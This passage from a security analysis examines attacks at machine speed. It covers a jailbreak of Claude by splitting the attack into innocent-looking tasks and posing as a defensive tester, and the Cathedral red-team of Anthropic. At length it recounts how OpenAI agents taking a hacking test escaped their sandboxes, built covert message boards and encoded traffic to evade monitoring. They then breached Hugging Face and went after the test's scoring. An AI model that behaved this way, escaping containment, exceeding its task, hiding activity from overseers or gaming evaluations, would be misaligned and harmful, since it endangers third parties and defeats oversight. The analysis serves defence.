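The formula explicitly applies only to reactive controls, such as the firm's monitoring service, because they depend on a person or program noticing the attack and responding in time. Structural controls, such as denying the website's account permission to export the customer table, work even if nobody notices the attack.

D and R don't matter for the missing permission, because working faster doesn't help an attacker who needs a connection that doesn't exist. MalwareTech writes that no amount of AI will outrun "credentials not being accessible in the first place".

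Some measures that look structural only cause delay. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) warns against relying on measures that work by making an attack tedious, such as extra machines to pass through or login codes sent by text message. In Schwartau's terms, these add to P, but an attacker that doesn't tire can remove most of the added time. Anthropic recommends eliminating network paths rather than just making them inconvenient to use.

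Anthropic lists rate limits, which cap how many requests someone can make in a given time, among its weak measures, while TrustedSec counts them among the controls that still work at machine speed. TrustedSec's website suggests a way to reconcile the two views. A limit of one record a second holds a fast attacker to the same rate as a slow one, unless the attacker can get around it by using many accounts. But the limit only slows the attack, and the delay helps only if someone is watching for it.

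Expiring credentials, which Anthropic recommends, are another mixed case. A token that expires after an hour stops working even if nobody has noticed the theft. This is a serious obstacle to someone who steals it on Friday and plans to use it on Monday, but it may not affect an attacker who needs only ten minutes.

### How quickly an attacker can search for flaws

Even a purely structural control depends on time, because people build it from software and settings, either of which may contain a mistake. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder discussed comparing an attacker's resources with the work factor, the effort needed to defeat a mechanism. Sometimes the work factor is easy to calculate. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which might be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer making a million guesses a second can try them all in less than half a second.

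They then explained why the calculation often can't be made. It may be logically impossible to defeat a well-designed mechanism by trying every possibility, so the attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or search for an error in the mechanism's implementation. They wrote that reliable estimates of how long that takes are very difficult to make.

A structural control therefore does have a protection time, which is the time an attacker needs to find a way through it. Defenders could usually treat this time as very long when the search required scarce experts. AI has shortened it, but the firm's administrators cannot work out by how much for their own firewall.

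TrustedSec describes a 2026 case involving WordPress, website software that has half a billion installations and whose code people have been examining for more than twenty years. Adam Kues, a researcher at the company Searchlight Cyber, set four AI agents to look for a way that an outsider could take over an ordinary WordPress site without logging in, and he had one within a weekend. WordPress issued fixes and forced sites to update automatically. TrustedSec cautions that another person could point the same model at the same code and find nothing.

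The agents searched a copy of the code, so nothing had yet happened on any site for its owner to notice, however good the monitoring. In an attack prepared this way, detection can begin only when the attacker arrives with a working method, and P, measured from that moment, may be a matter of minutes.

Mistakes in the firm's own settings, such as a forgotten firewall exception, are different because they exist only on its network. The attacker has to look for them there, and the refused connections leave traces. Bejtlich's point about spreading intrusions applies here, and monitoring can help protect the structural controls. But the monitoring has to be quick, because an AI agent may try in an hour what would have taken a person weeks, leaving the firm an hour to notice.

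An attacker can therefore search and move at different speeds. One who moves quickly between machines but searches poorly will outpace a slow response team but get stuck at a well-made barrier, which an attacker who searches well may get through even when moving slowly.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search as a race to find a flaw. The defender first commits to an investment, and the attacker then chooses how hard to search. If the attacker chooses the most profitable effort, the chance of compromise is

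1 − √(mμ/θ), where θ = vr/c.

In this formula, m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, and μ is the rate at which it recovers from a compromise. For the attacker, v is the value of remaining in control, r is the productivity of the search, and c is the cost of searching. Once mμ exceeds θ, searching is no longer worthwhile and the chance is zero.

If mμ is a quarter of θ, the chance of compromise is 50%. If AI then doubles the attacker's productivity and halves the cost, θ quadruples and the chance rises to 75%. To get back to 50%, the defender would have to double both the rate at which it finds flaws and the rate at which it recovers. These figures aren't forecasts, because real systems have many flaws and some attackers ignore cost. But the formula multiplies the defender's two rates, so faster discovery and faster recovery together reduce the chance of compromise.

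But keeping pace with attackers may not be enough. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a stock of exposed weaknesses that grows as flaws are discovered and shrinks as defenders fix them. With illustrative numbers, if only attackers become four times as fast, the expected size of the attack surface rises from about 42% to 81%. If defenders also become four times as fast, the number of exploits per unit of time still quadruples, from 2.06 to 8.24, because everything in the model happens four times as fast.

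Defenders can also leave attackers fewer bugs to find. Anderson suggested doing this with a single fix that removes a whole class of bugs, or by making the security-critical part of a system small enough for its owners to find every bug in it. The firm's barriers differ greatly in this respect. A backup disk in a locked drawer gives a remote attacker no code to examine. The firewall in front of the database runs a large program, and security products have zero-days like other software.

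## What attack at machine speed means and what has been measured

An attack runs at machine speed when human attention no longer limits its pace, breadth or duration. This definition covers at least five quantities, and an attacker can be fast on one and slow on another. The quantities are also relevant to different premises of the argument for assuming compromise.

| Quantity | Premise it bears on |
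|---|---|
| Actions per minute | Defenders can act before the attacker finishes |
| Routes tried in parallel | Prevention eventually fails; defenders can limit the harm |
| Time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation | Prevention eventually fails |
| Breakout time, from the foothold to a second machine | Defenders can act before the attacker finishes |
| Time from entry to goal | Most of the harm comes after entry; defenders can act before the attacker finishes |

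Most of the published figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike sells software that detects and stops intrusions, Google's Mandiant investigates break-ins for clients, and Anthropic sells AI models that both attackers and their victims use. None of them has a random sample of attacks. If a firm's own staff stop an intruder in five minutes, they have no reason to call Mandiant, and Anthropic sees only attackers who use its models.

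### Actions per minute and parallel routes

The best-known figure for the rate of actions comes from a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic believes with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, often several per second. Anthropic originally wrote "thousands of requests per second", which was hundreds of times too high, and corrected it the next day.

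Even at the corrected rate of two requests a second, an agent makes 7,200 requests in an hour, which would take a person making one a minute 15 eight-hour days. But password-guessing programs have been much faster for decades, and a high request count is weak evidence of progress. Claude put some of its effort into credentials it had made up, and it sometimes reported public information as a secret it had extracted. A high rate of action gives defenders less time only if the actions advance the attack, and it also gives them more activity to notice.

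Breadth probably matters more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful route with small changes for each company. The aim was to get hold of an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to do so failed. In another, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the activist's success rate of one in three isn't typical.

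More attempts make a foothold more likely, even if no attacker becomes more skilled. Suppose one attacker a year used to try to break into the firm with 200 staff, with a 5% chance of success. If AI makes small firms worth attacking and 20 attackers now try each year, each with the same 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The numbers are invented, and real attempts wouldn't be independent as the calculation assumes, but Anthropic reports that lower costs make previously marginal targets worthwhile.

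Parallel work also helps an attacker who is already inside, because several agents can look for gaps in the internal barriers at once. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose lead agent divided network exploration among many other agents. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It kept its target lists and stolen credentials between sessions, so an agent could resume a campaign where the last one had stopped, and the agents continued some of the research while their operators were away. Such a group is more likely to find a firewall exception that a human intruder would miss because the search is tedious.

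Attackers often avoid the cost of running so many agents by stealing the keys that companies use to buy access to AI models. They then run their attacks on the victim's account and under the victim's name. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. In the model from *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, a cheaper search raises the chance of compromise, and a stolen key brings the attacker's bill close to zero.

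### From a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation

Updating promptly prevents an attack only if the update arrives before the attacker does. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before disclosure, when the public did not yet know of them or have a fix. The figure comes from *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's annual report by another security company, Positive Technologies.

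The average doesn't establish Positive Technologies' conclusion that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a fix or disclosure, though they may well do so. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the fix comes out and a tenth 97 days before. The average is minus seven days, but a firm that installs every update within two days fixes nine of the ten flaws before attackers exploit them. A firm deciding how fast to update needs the whole distribution rather than the mean.

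A later CrowdStrike report apparently comes closer to that. According to The Deep View, a technology newsletter, it found that attackers hit 88% of known flaws within two days. This presumably means 88% of the flaws that CrowdStrike saw attackers use, since attackers ignore most published flaws. If so, a firm that takes a week to test and install updates is usually too late for the flaws that attackers use. The US agency in CISA's account had 11 days to patch in 2024 and still did not do so in time.

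AI can also help attackers find flaws before anyone discloses them. The Chinese-speaking group had agents examine the software of network appliances around the clock, and one of these efforts found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Google's analysts counted 90 exploited zero-days in all of 2025, but the two numbers aren't comparable because a possible flaw may turn out to be unusable. However, the group also confirmed in its own laboratory several unknown flaws in a major security product.

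Faster exploitation of software flaws doesn't change the other ways attackers get in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of the 2025 cases where Mandiant could identify the entry point, so keeping software perfectly updated would not have prevented most of these intrusions. Another 11% began with phone calls that tricked staff.

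In October 2026, many website owners expected exploitation at machine speed. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web (2026), in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, reported the release of fixes on October 21. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would outpace the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

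By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, so at least one attacker had a working method within five days. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

This is reasonable evidence against conspicuous damage, such as thousands of sites held to ransom. It is weaker evidence against quiet intrusions, because victims usually take longer than five days to notice one. It also doesn't show that attackers with AI are slow, since some of the most attractive targets restricted access or installed updates in the meantime. Restricting access is a structural control, though it inconvenienced the sites' readers.

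### From the first machine to the second

Breakout time is the period between an attacker's first access and their move to another system. If defenders isolate the first machine within that period, they lose only that machine.

The average breakout time for criminals seeking profit fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike's annual *Global Threat Report* (2026). *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives the earlier averages as 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. CrowdStrike calls the drop from 48 to 29 minutes a 65% increase in speed, which is equivalent to a 40% reduction in time. Palmer describes breakout time as lasting until the attacker has left with the data, but that is a different and usually longer interval.

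The average leaves out spies, and also any intruder who never reached a second machine, including those a good firewall stopped. It therefore covers only attacks that had already partly succeeded, and a firm can't learn from it how long its own barriers would hold.

Schwartau's example network, with its exposure time of 9 minutes and 10 seconds, would now contain the average criminal with almost 20 minutes to spare, but not the fastest one. The firm that needs 24 hours to notice and respond would have been too slow to stop an attacker from breaking out at the average speed in any of the four years.

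AI probably doesn't explain the whole fall. CrowdStrike's announcement reports it alongside an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks, and the two trends may be connected, but the average had already dropped by 36 minutes between 2022 and 2024. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, gave Palmer a more mundane reason. He said criminals increasingly log in with stolen credentials instead of hacking in, and they meet very little resistance because they look like legitimate users.

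Criminals often specialise, with one group breaking into a network and passing the access to another, which does the serious damage. The median time before this hand-off, as measured by Mandiant, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the second group's tools during the initial infection. The groups had arranged this beforehand and used ordinary software, so the drop can be explained without AI.

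That change still matters to defenders. An administrator who sees a minor infection from a malicious advertisement might once have put it off until the afternoon. Now the ransomware gang may have its connection before she sees the alert. This is a machine-speed attack by any sensible definition, and a script can carry it out, much as one did in the break-in that Dr. Dobb's described in 2001.

A script, though, follows steps its writer chose in advance, and it usually fails when the victim's network isn't what the writer expected. Anthropic describes operators who gave an agent a stolen credential and a general goal, often without understanding the victim's systems. The agent examined the network, wrote programs to suit it, ran them and tried again. AI therefore does more to increase the number of unfamiliar networks in which an attacker can move quickly than to shorten the fastest attack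 times.

### From entry to goal

SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that in one intrusion CrowdStrike observed, data began to leave within four minutes of entry. This is a single extreme case, and the four minutes don't include the time needed to finish the theft.

Attacks in which AI did much of the work took longer than that. Anthropic describes several by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. One affiliate started with a single stolen token belonging to a software developer and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another breach went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

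In a third case, the attackers broke into a company that provides software to businesses and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work. Most of the harm came after entry, and the blast radius extended well beyond the company they broke into.

Detection, by contrast, became slower in Mandiant's figures. The median dwell time, which is how long an attacker is inside before being discovered, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, Positive Technologies reports, and it can reach four months in espionage cases. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to sophisticated spies and to insiders who want long-term, stealthy access. Because these attackers want to stay rather than move fast, defenders have more time to notice them.

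Dwell time and attack time come from different victims, but comparing them is still useful. A firm that takes 14 days (336 hours) to discover an intruder loses its database whether the attacker needs 48 hours or three. The fourth premise was already false for this firm before AI made attacks faster. Firms that had become good at detection, and could catch an intruder in, say, ten hours, have the most to lose from faster attacks.

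Attackers can also use AI to delay detection. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software, and to rewrite the software until none did. Defenders used to slow such groups down by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the groups to build new ones. Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now get around detections faster than defenders can produce them, "at least in theory". Rewriting the software helps attackers evade products that look for known malicious programs, but it does much less to hide unusual behaviour on the network.

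This sort of effort can also undermine recovery. The French-speaking activist tampered with a victim's backups, presumably so that restoring them would bring the attack back. NIST's advice to check a backup's integrity covers this case.

### What human operators still decided

In the 2025 spying campaign, people chose the targets and built the system that directed the agents. They also had to get past Claude's training against harmful requests, which they did by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and telling Claude it worked for a security company doing defensive tests.

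Claude then explored the targets' systems, identified the most valuable databases and wrote programs to exploit the flaws it found. It collected credentials, copied data out and sorted the data by its value as intelligence. It also wrote up the operation for use in planning the next stage. At several points it returned to its operators for review and direction.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. That percentage measures labour rather than control, because people still made some of the decisions, including whom to attack. The attackers got into only a small number of the roughly 30 targets.

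Those decisions also limited the campaign's speed. It ran at machine speed between them, but it still depended on a person being available to answer. If five decisions each wait half an hour for an answer, the delay totals two and a half hours, nearly as long as the whole three-hour takeover of the cloud systems.

By 2026 some attackers had removed more of these pauses. Anthropic found groups of agents that explored, broke into and stole from several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. It also found scheduled programs that renewed stolen access and copied files with nobody involved. People still mostly chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

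How autonomously an AI system operates in an attack is a poor guide to how much harm the attack does. In the 2026 cases, a person directed every step of several of the most serious compromises. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and deceptive messages. Separate administrator accounts and restricted permissions obstruct these methods whether a person or an AI agent uses them, so defenders can justify these measures without knowing how much of an attack AI carried out.

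### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral found paths into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Four former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. The startup was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outside researchers to test its systems and report what they find.

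They got in through flaws in software that Anthropic had bought from other companies for tasks such as sales and administration. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some contact and account details of customers and partners. They did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model).

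The 12 hours don't include Cathedral's earlier attempts. Anthropic says the startup spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the bought software. The figure is closer to the length of the successful search than to the time from entry to goal.

That failure and the later success are good evidence that prevention eventually fails for a company that depends on software it buys. They are less useful for estimating how often AI agents succeed, because companies that attack a target and fail rarely announce it.

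The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral described it as a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

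Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to slant their accounts. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that Cathedral sells AI security tools, is valued by investors at $1.4 billion, and has at least three federal agencies as paying customers. Anthropic has customers to reassure. The most useful opinion is probably that of Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the Washington Post's request. According to a Chinese report on the Post's story, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He also said that the risk from connecting outside software is common and hard to manage, but that Anthropic could have done better.

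The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. That is far faster than Mandiant's median of 14 days. But the agents had already reached the salaries and the messages, so a criminal in their place could have kept copies.

Anthropic's internal barriers may have protected the model weights, and the result is what a well-separated system would produce. But if Cathedral was deliberately limiting what it touched, its agents may never have tested the barrier around the weights, whereas a thief would have had no reason to hold back.

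## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's live systems. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were trying to raise their score. No person chose Hugging Face as the target, whereas people at Cathedral chose Anthropic. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had monitoring and internal barriers, and both have published long accounts of what went wrong, so the case is an unusually good test of the principle.

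OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. By then Hugging Face, the victim, had published a short notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and a much fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides an outside view. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

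The three spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs. OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them about $400,000 of free access to its models. It also set the limits of their work. Nearly everything they read dated from July 7 to July 13, the period that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives for the assignment. Their remit did not include judging OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The three therefore examined the figures for scale and the account of motive independently, but the explanation of why the defences failed comes mainly from the two companies.

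### How a package service became a way out

OpenAI gave each test run its own container and controlled the network separately. Agents fetched software packages from an internet-connected proxy, JFrog's Artifactory. Many runs could reach the same copy of Artifactory and logged in to it with the same credential.

The trouble started in training, two months before the attack. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to trick the package service into fetching the files, failed, and left a file of its own there in the process. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note in the service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the notes and added more, using the package service as a message board. They did not have to hack the service to do this, since the shared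 credential already let them write to it.

By May 26 agents had found a flaw that let them request outside pages through the package service. On June 26 they found another, previously unknown flaw that let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They ran their own programs on the service until their activity overloaded it on July 4. OpenAI then took it offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new runs and blocked the route the agents had used.

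The rebuilt service came online early on July 6, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. Later that day they had a new message board, this time with messages written as folder names. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the new channel needed no login, so withdrawing the shared credential didn't block it.

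On July 9, two agents, working separately, took full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, so the agent went through the package service instead. Dubach describes the design problem in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*: "An allowed dependency became an Internet path."

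### From leaked credentials to Hugging Face's clusters

Once outside, the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open to anyone, with no login required, and used it as their base for the rest of the campaign. OpenAI dates the first commands there to 08:30 UTC on July 9, while Hugging Face's timeline shows agents already running commands with full rights at 04:01. Both companies reconstructed these times from incomplete logs, so differences of an hour or two between events are unreliable.

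On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It confirmed that the accounts could upload material and posted the credentials to the message board.

The agents needed only the ability to upload a dataset to break into Hugging Face, which processes its users' datasets with programs called workers. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to return private files from the machine it ran on, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, the live systems that serve its users. That afternoon, agents used a different flaw to run their own commands on a worker. That evening, they took control of a node, one of the machines that run the workers, and then of clusters, which are groups of nodes managed together.

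By July 13 they had run commands on 41 workers and copied four private code repositories. They had also used a stolen key to join Hugging Face's private network, where, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they could reach 181 devices.

### What the agents were after

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each of which requires a working attack on a piece of software. A successful attack yields a code, called a flag, which the agent submits as proof. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

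Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, report that within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce a correct one for any task. The agents held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that check worked. Early accounts of the incident had instead said that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

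OpenAI had never switched such a check on. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking anybody.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He described it as mapping out what it could do, with some caution. When an intruder isn't trying to damage a system, the system may survive for reasons unrelated to its defences.

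OpenAI traced the habit to training. When the intended tools were missing or broken, models had sometimes completed a task by exploring and exploiting the machines around them, and had earned a reward for it. In one exercise, an agent told to set the time on a social media post found no control for this, so it gave itself administrator rights over the machine and used them to change the time. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (training models to act as intended) as of security. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its coding product cut the rate at which models tried to attack out-of-bounds systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the original. That is encouraging, but a sandbox still has to hold when a model does try.

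### Scale and coordination

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The main attacker was a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

The agents developed a division of labour. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this one. Agents used agreed words to claim shared equipment or tell others to stop, but they still interfered with each other and argued.

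Some agents looked for others that had little of their working budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but tell the rest something useful. An agent working alone could not have learned anything this way, because the experiment would have ended its run. Earlier automated attacks might have used many copies of a program, but the copies didn't give up their own goals for one another.

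After one agent found the flaw that exposed private files and another reproduced it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and switched to attacking Hugging Face. More than 90% of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time, including every central coordinator the investigators identified. The investigators don't know why. The attack lost much of its force then, more than a day before Hugging Face cut it off.

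### Under three actions a minute

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 attacker actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. Its replay page, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The period is just under 108 hours, so the average is

17,613 ÷ (107.8 × 60) ≈ 2.7 actions a minute.

On the busiest day, July 11, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about 5.3 a minute. A person taking one action a minute would need 37 eight-hour days to complete the whole campaign, and a team of eight could do it in a working week. The 2025 spying campaign against users of other companies' systems peaked at several requests a second.

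The count is a minimum because the company rebuilt the actions from the logs of a single outside sandbox, according to the passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports finding more than 80,000 of the agents' payloads, or pieces of attack code, in public view. Hugging Face said that these duplicated payloads it already knew about, and payloads are not the same unit as actions. But even 80,000 actions in the same period would average only about 12 a minute. That average also hides any bursts, and a single action may have been a program that did a hundred things.

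Still, the attack's speed doesn't explain why it succeeded. By OpenAI's times, the agents took at most 1 hour and 51 minutes to get from one worker to several. Criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move to a second system, according to CrowdStrike. The comparison is rough, since the agents probably reached the additional workers by repeating their original method of entry, but it gives no reason to think the agents were exceptionally fast.

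The attack's breadth explains more than its speed. Several hundred agents could each pursue a different idea, and a failed attempt barely set the group back. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's lesson that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster, and leave defenders with more evidence to read. Only the second of these effects is about speed, and it is the speed of recovering from failure. In the hypothetical example of a database with 20 routes to it, this attacker would try all 20 and then look for more.

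Persistence mattered at least as much. When an agent's run ended, its notes stayed on the message board for the next agent. When OpenAI closed one flaw in the package service, agents found another, and on July 13 they used yet another to become administrators again. A human intruder might have given up after losing six weeks' work to a rebuild. According to Willison, JFrog's notes for its repaired version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff.

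### Hugging Face's 47 hours

The table applies Schwartau's condition, that protection time must exceed detection time plus response time, to the Hugging Face intrusion. Hours are counted from the first command an agent ran on a worker. The times for node control, cluster control and the last action come from noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, and the others come from OpenAI.

| Event at Hugging Face | Time (UTC) | Hours from first command |
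|---|---|---|
| A worker returns private files, including credentials | July 11, 04:38 | −11.5 |
| First command on a worker | July 11, 16:07 | 0 |
| Control of a node | July 11, 19:53 | 3.8 |
| Administrator access to several clusters | July 11, 22:43 | 6.6 |
| Private source code copied out | July 13, 00:50 | 32.7 |
| Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut access | July 13, 14:14 | 46.1 |

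Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents went from foothold to node control in 4 hours and 53 minutes, which implies that Hugging Face dates the foothold about an hour earlier than OpenAI does. Counting from that earlier time, containment took about 47 hours, so Hugging Face would have had to detect and respond nearly ten times as fast to keep the agents off the node.

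But protection time depends on what is being protected. A team that had cut the agents off 24 hours after the first command would have lost the node and the clusters but kept its source code. A team that had reacted to the exposed files at 04:38 would have had more than 11 hours before any agent ran a command. So the inequality failed by a wide margin for the node and a fairly small margin for the code.

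Noze reports that several layers of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but no one raised their priority or connected them at the time. In its first notice, Hugging Face credited AI-assisted correlation of signals with finding the intrusion. Both accounts can be true if the correlation eventually worked but came too late to stop much of the attack.

July 11 was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that staff had not been responding promptly to weekend alerts. The agents attacked when they found a way in, and neither company's account indicates that they chose the weekend.

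The agents' traffic was also hard to read. They passed instructions and stolen material through ordinary, reputable public web services, which many companies allow, and they encoded what they sent. A simple search of the logs later found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that a more careful analysis of the same logs recovered. Hugging Face finished the analysis with an AI model on its own machines after hosted models refused parts of the work.

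This defence required someone to check a handful of alerts on a Saturday evening and disconnect some workers, which a person could do without thinking at machine speed. But the attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut access, for reasons unrelated to its defences, and a full-strength swarm could have done far more damage in 47 hours.

### Four signals at OpenAI

OpenAI had much more time and several chances to use it.

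| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | An alert about probing of the internal network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert after the package service failed; staff found an unauthorised administrator | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known route; tests resumed on July 7 |
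| July 19 | An alert about unusual requests involving the package service's identities | Stopped ExploitGym, removed the agents' accounts and cut outbound access |

The most telling alert came on June 27, at most a little over a day after agents gained administrator rights over the package service on the evening of June 26. The responders knew that a hacking test was using the service to pass messages and to reach other machines, but they let it continue. The first command ran at Hugging Face two weeks later.

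In Schwartau's terms, detection time was about a day and response time had no limit, because the people responsible had decided that no response was needed. Even a slow human attacker would have had enough time to succeed.

The response on July 5 was prompt and competent by ordinary standards. Staff preserved the evidence, closed the flaw and told JFrog about it the next day. The fixes helped somewhat, since an attempt to regain administrator rights on July 9 failed and the agents needed four more days and a new flaw. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp what the message board meant. They repaired the service without addressing the agents, which had learned to look for more flaws in it. The rebuilt service kept its connection to the internet, and the same kind of test began using the service again.

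OpenAI has since expanded a system that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that the expanded system would have paged its security staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate itself and in hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents reasoned so openly about what they were doing.

Speed mattered more on July 19, when agents attacked OpenAI's internal systems in earnest. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had used a publicly known operating system flaw to take control of one of the underlying machines, a step that a quicker update might have prevented. They then gained administrator control of a cluster. At 17:34 one agent solved its assigned task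 by the intended kind of attack, and three minutes later responders began shutting down the test.

The alert worked, but the response took more than five and a half hours. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitor flagging something, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out danger within 30 minutes of being paged. Under those limits, the agents would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they read the secrets. Human staff can respond that quickly, but only if they are willing to stop expensive work on a suspicion.

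Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected any of this with Hugging Face. After Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on July 16, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On July 20 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have some stolen credentials cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had used them. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI discovered only then, a week after the attack ended, that it had been running the attacker.

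### What widened the damage and what held

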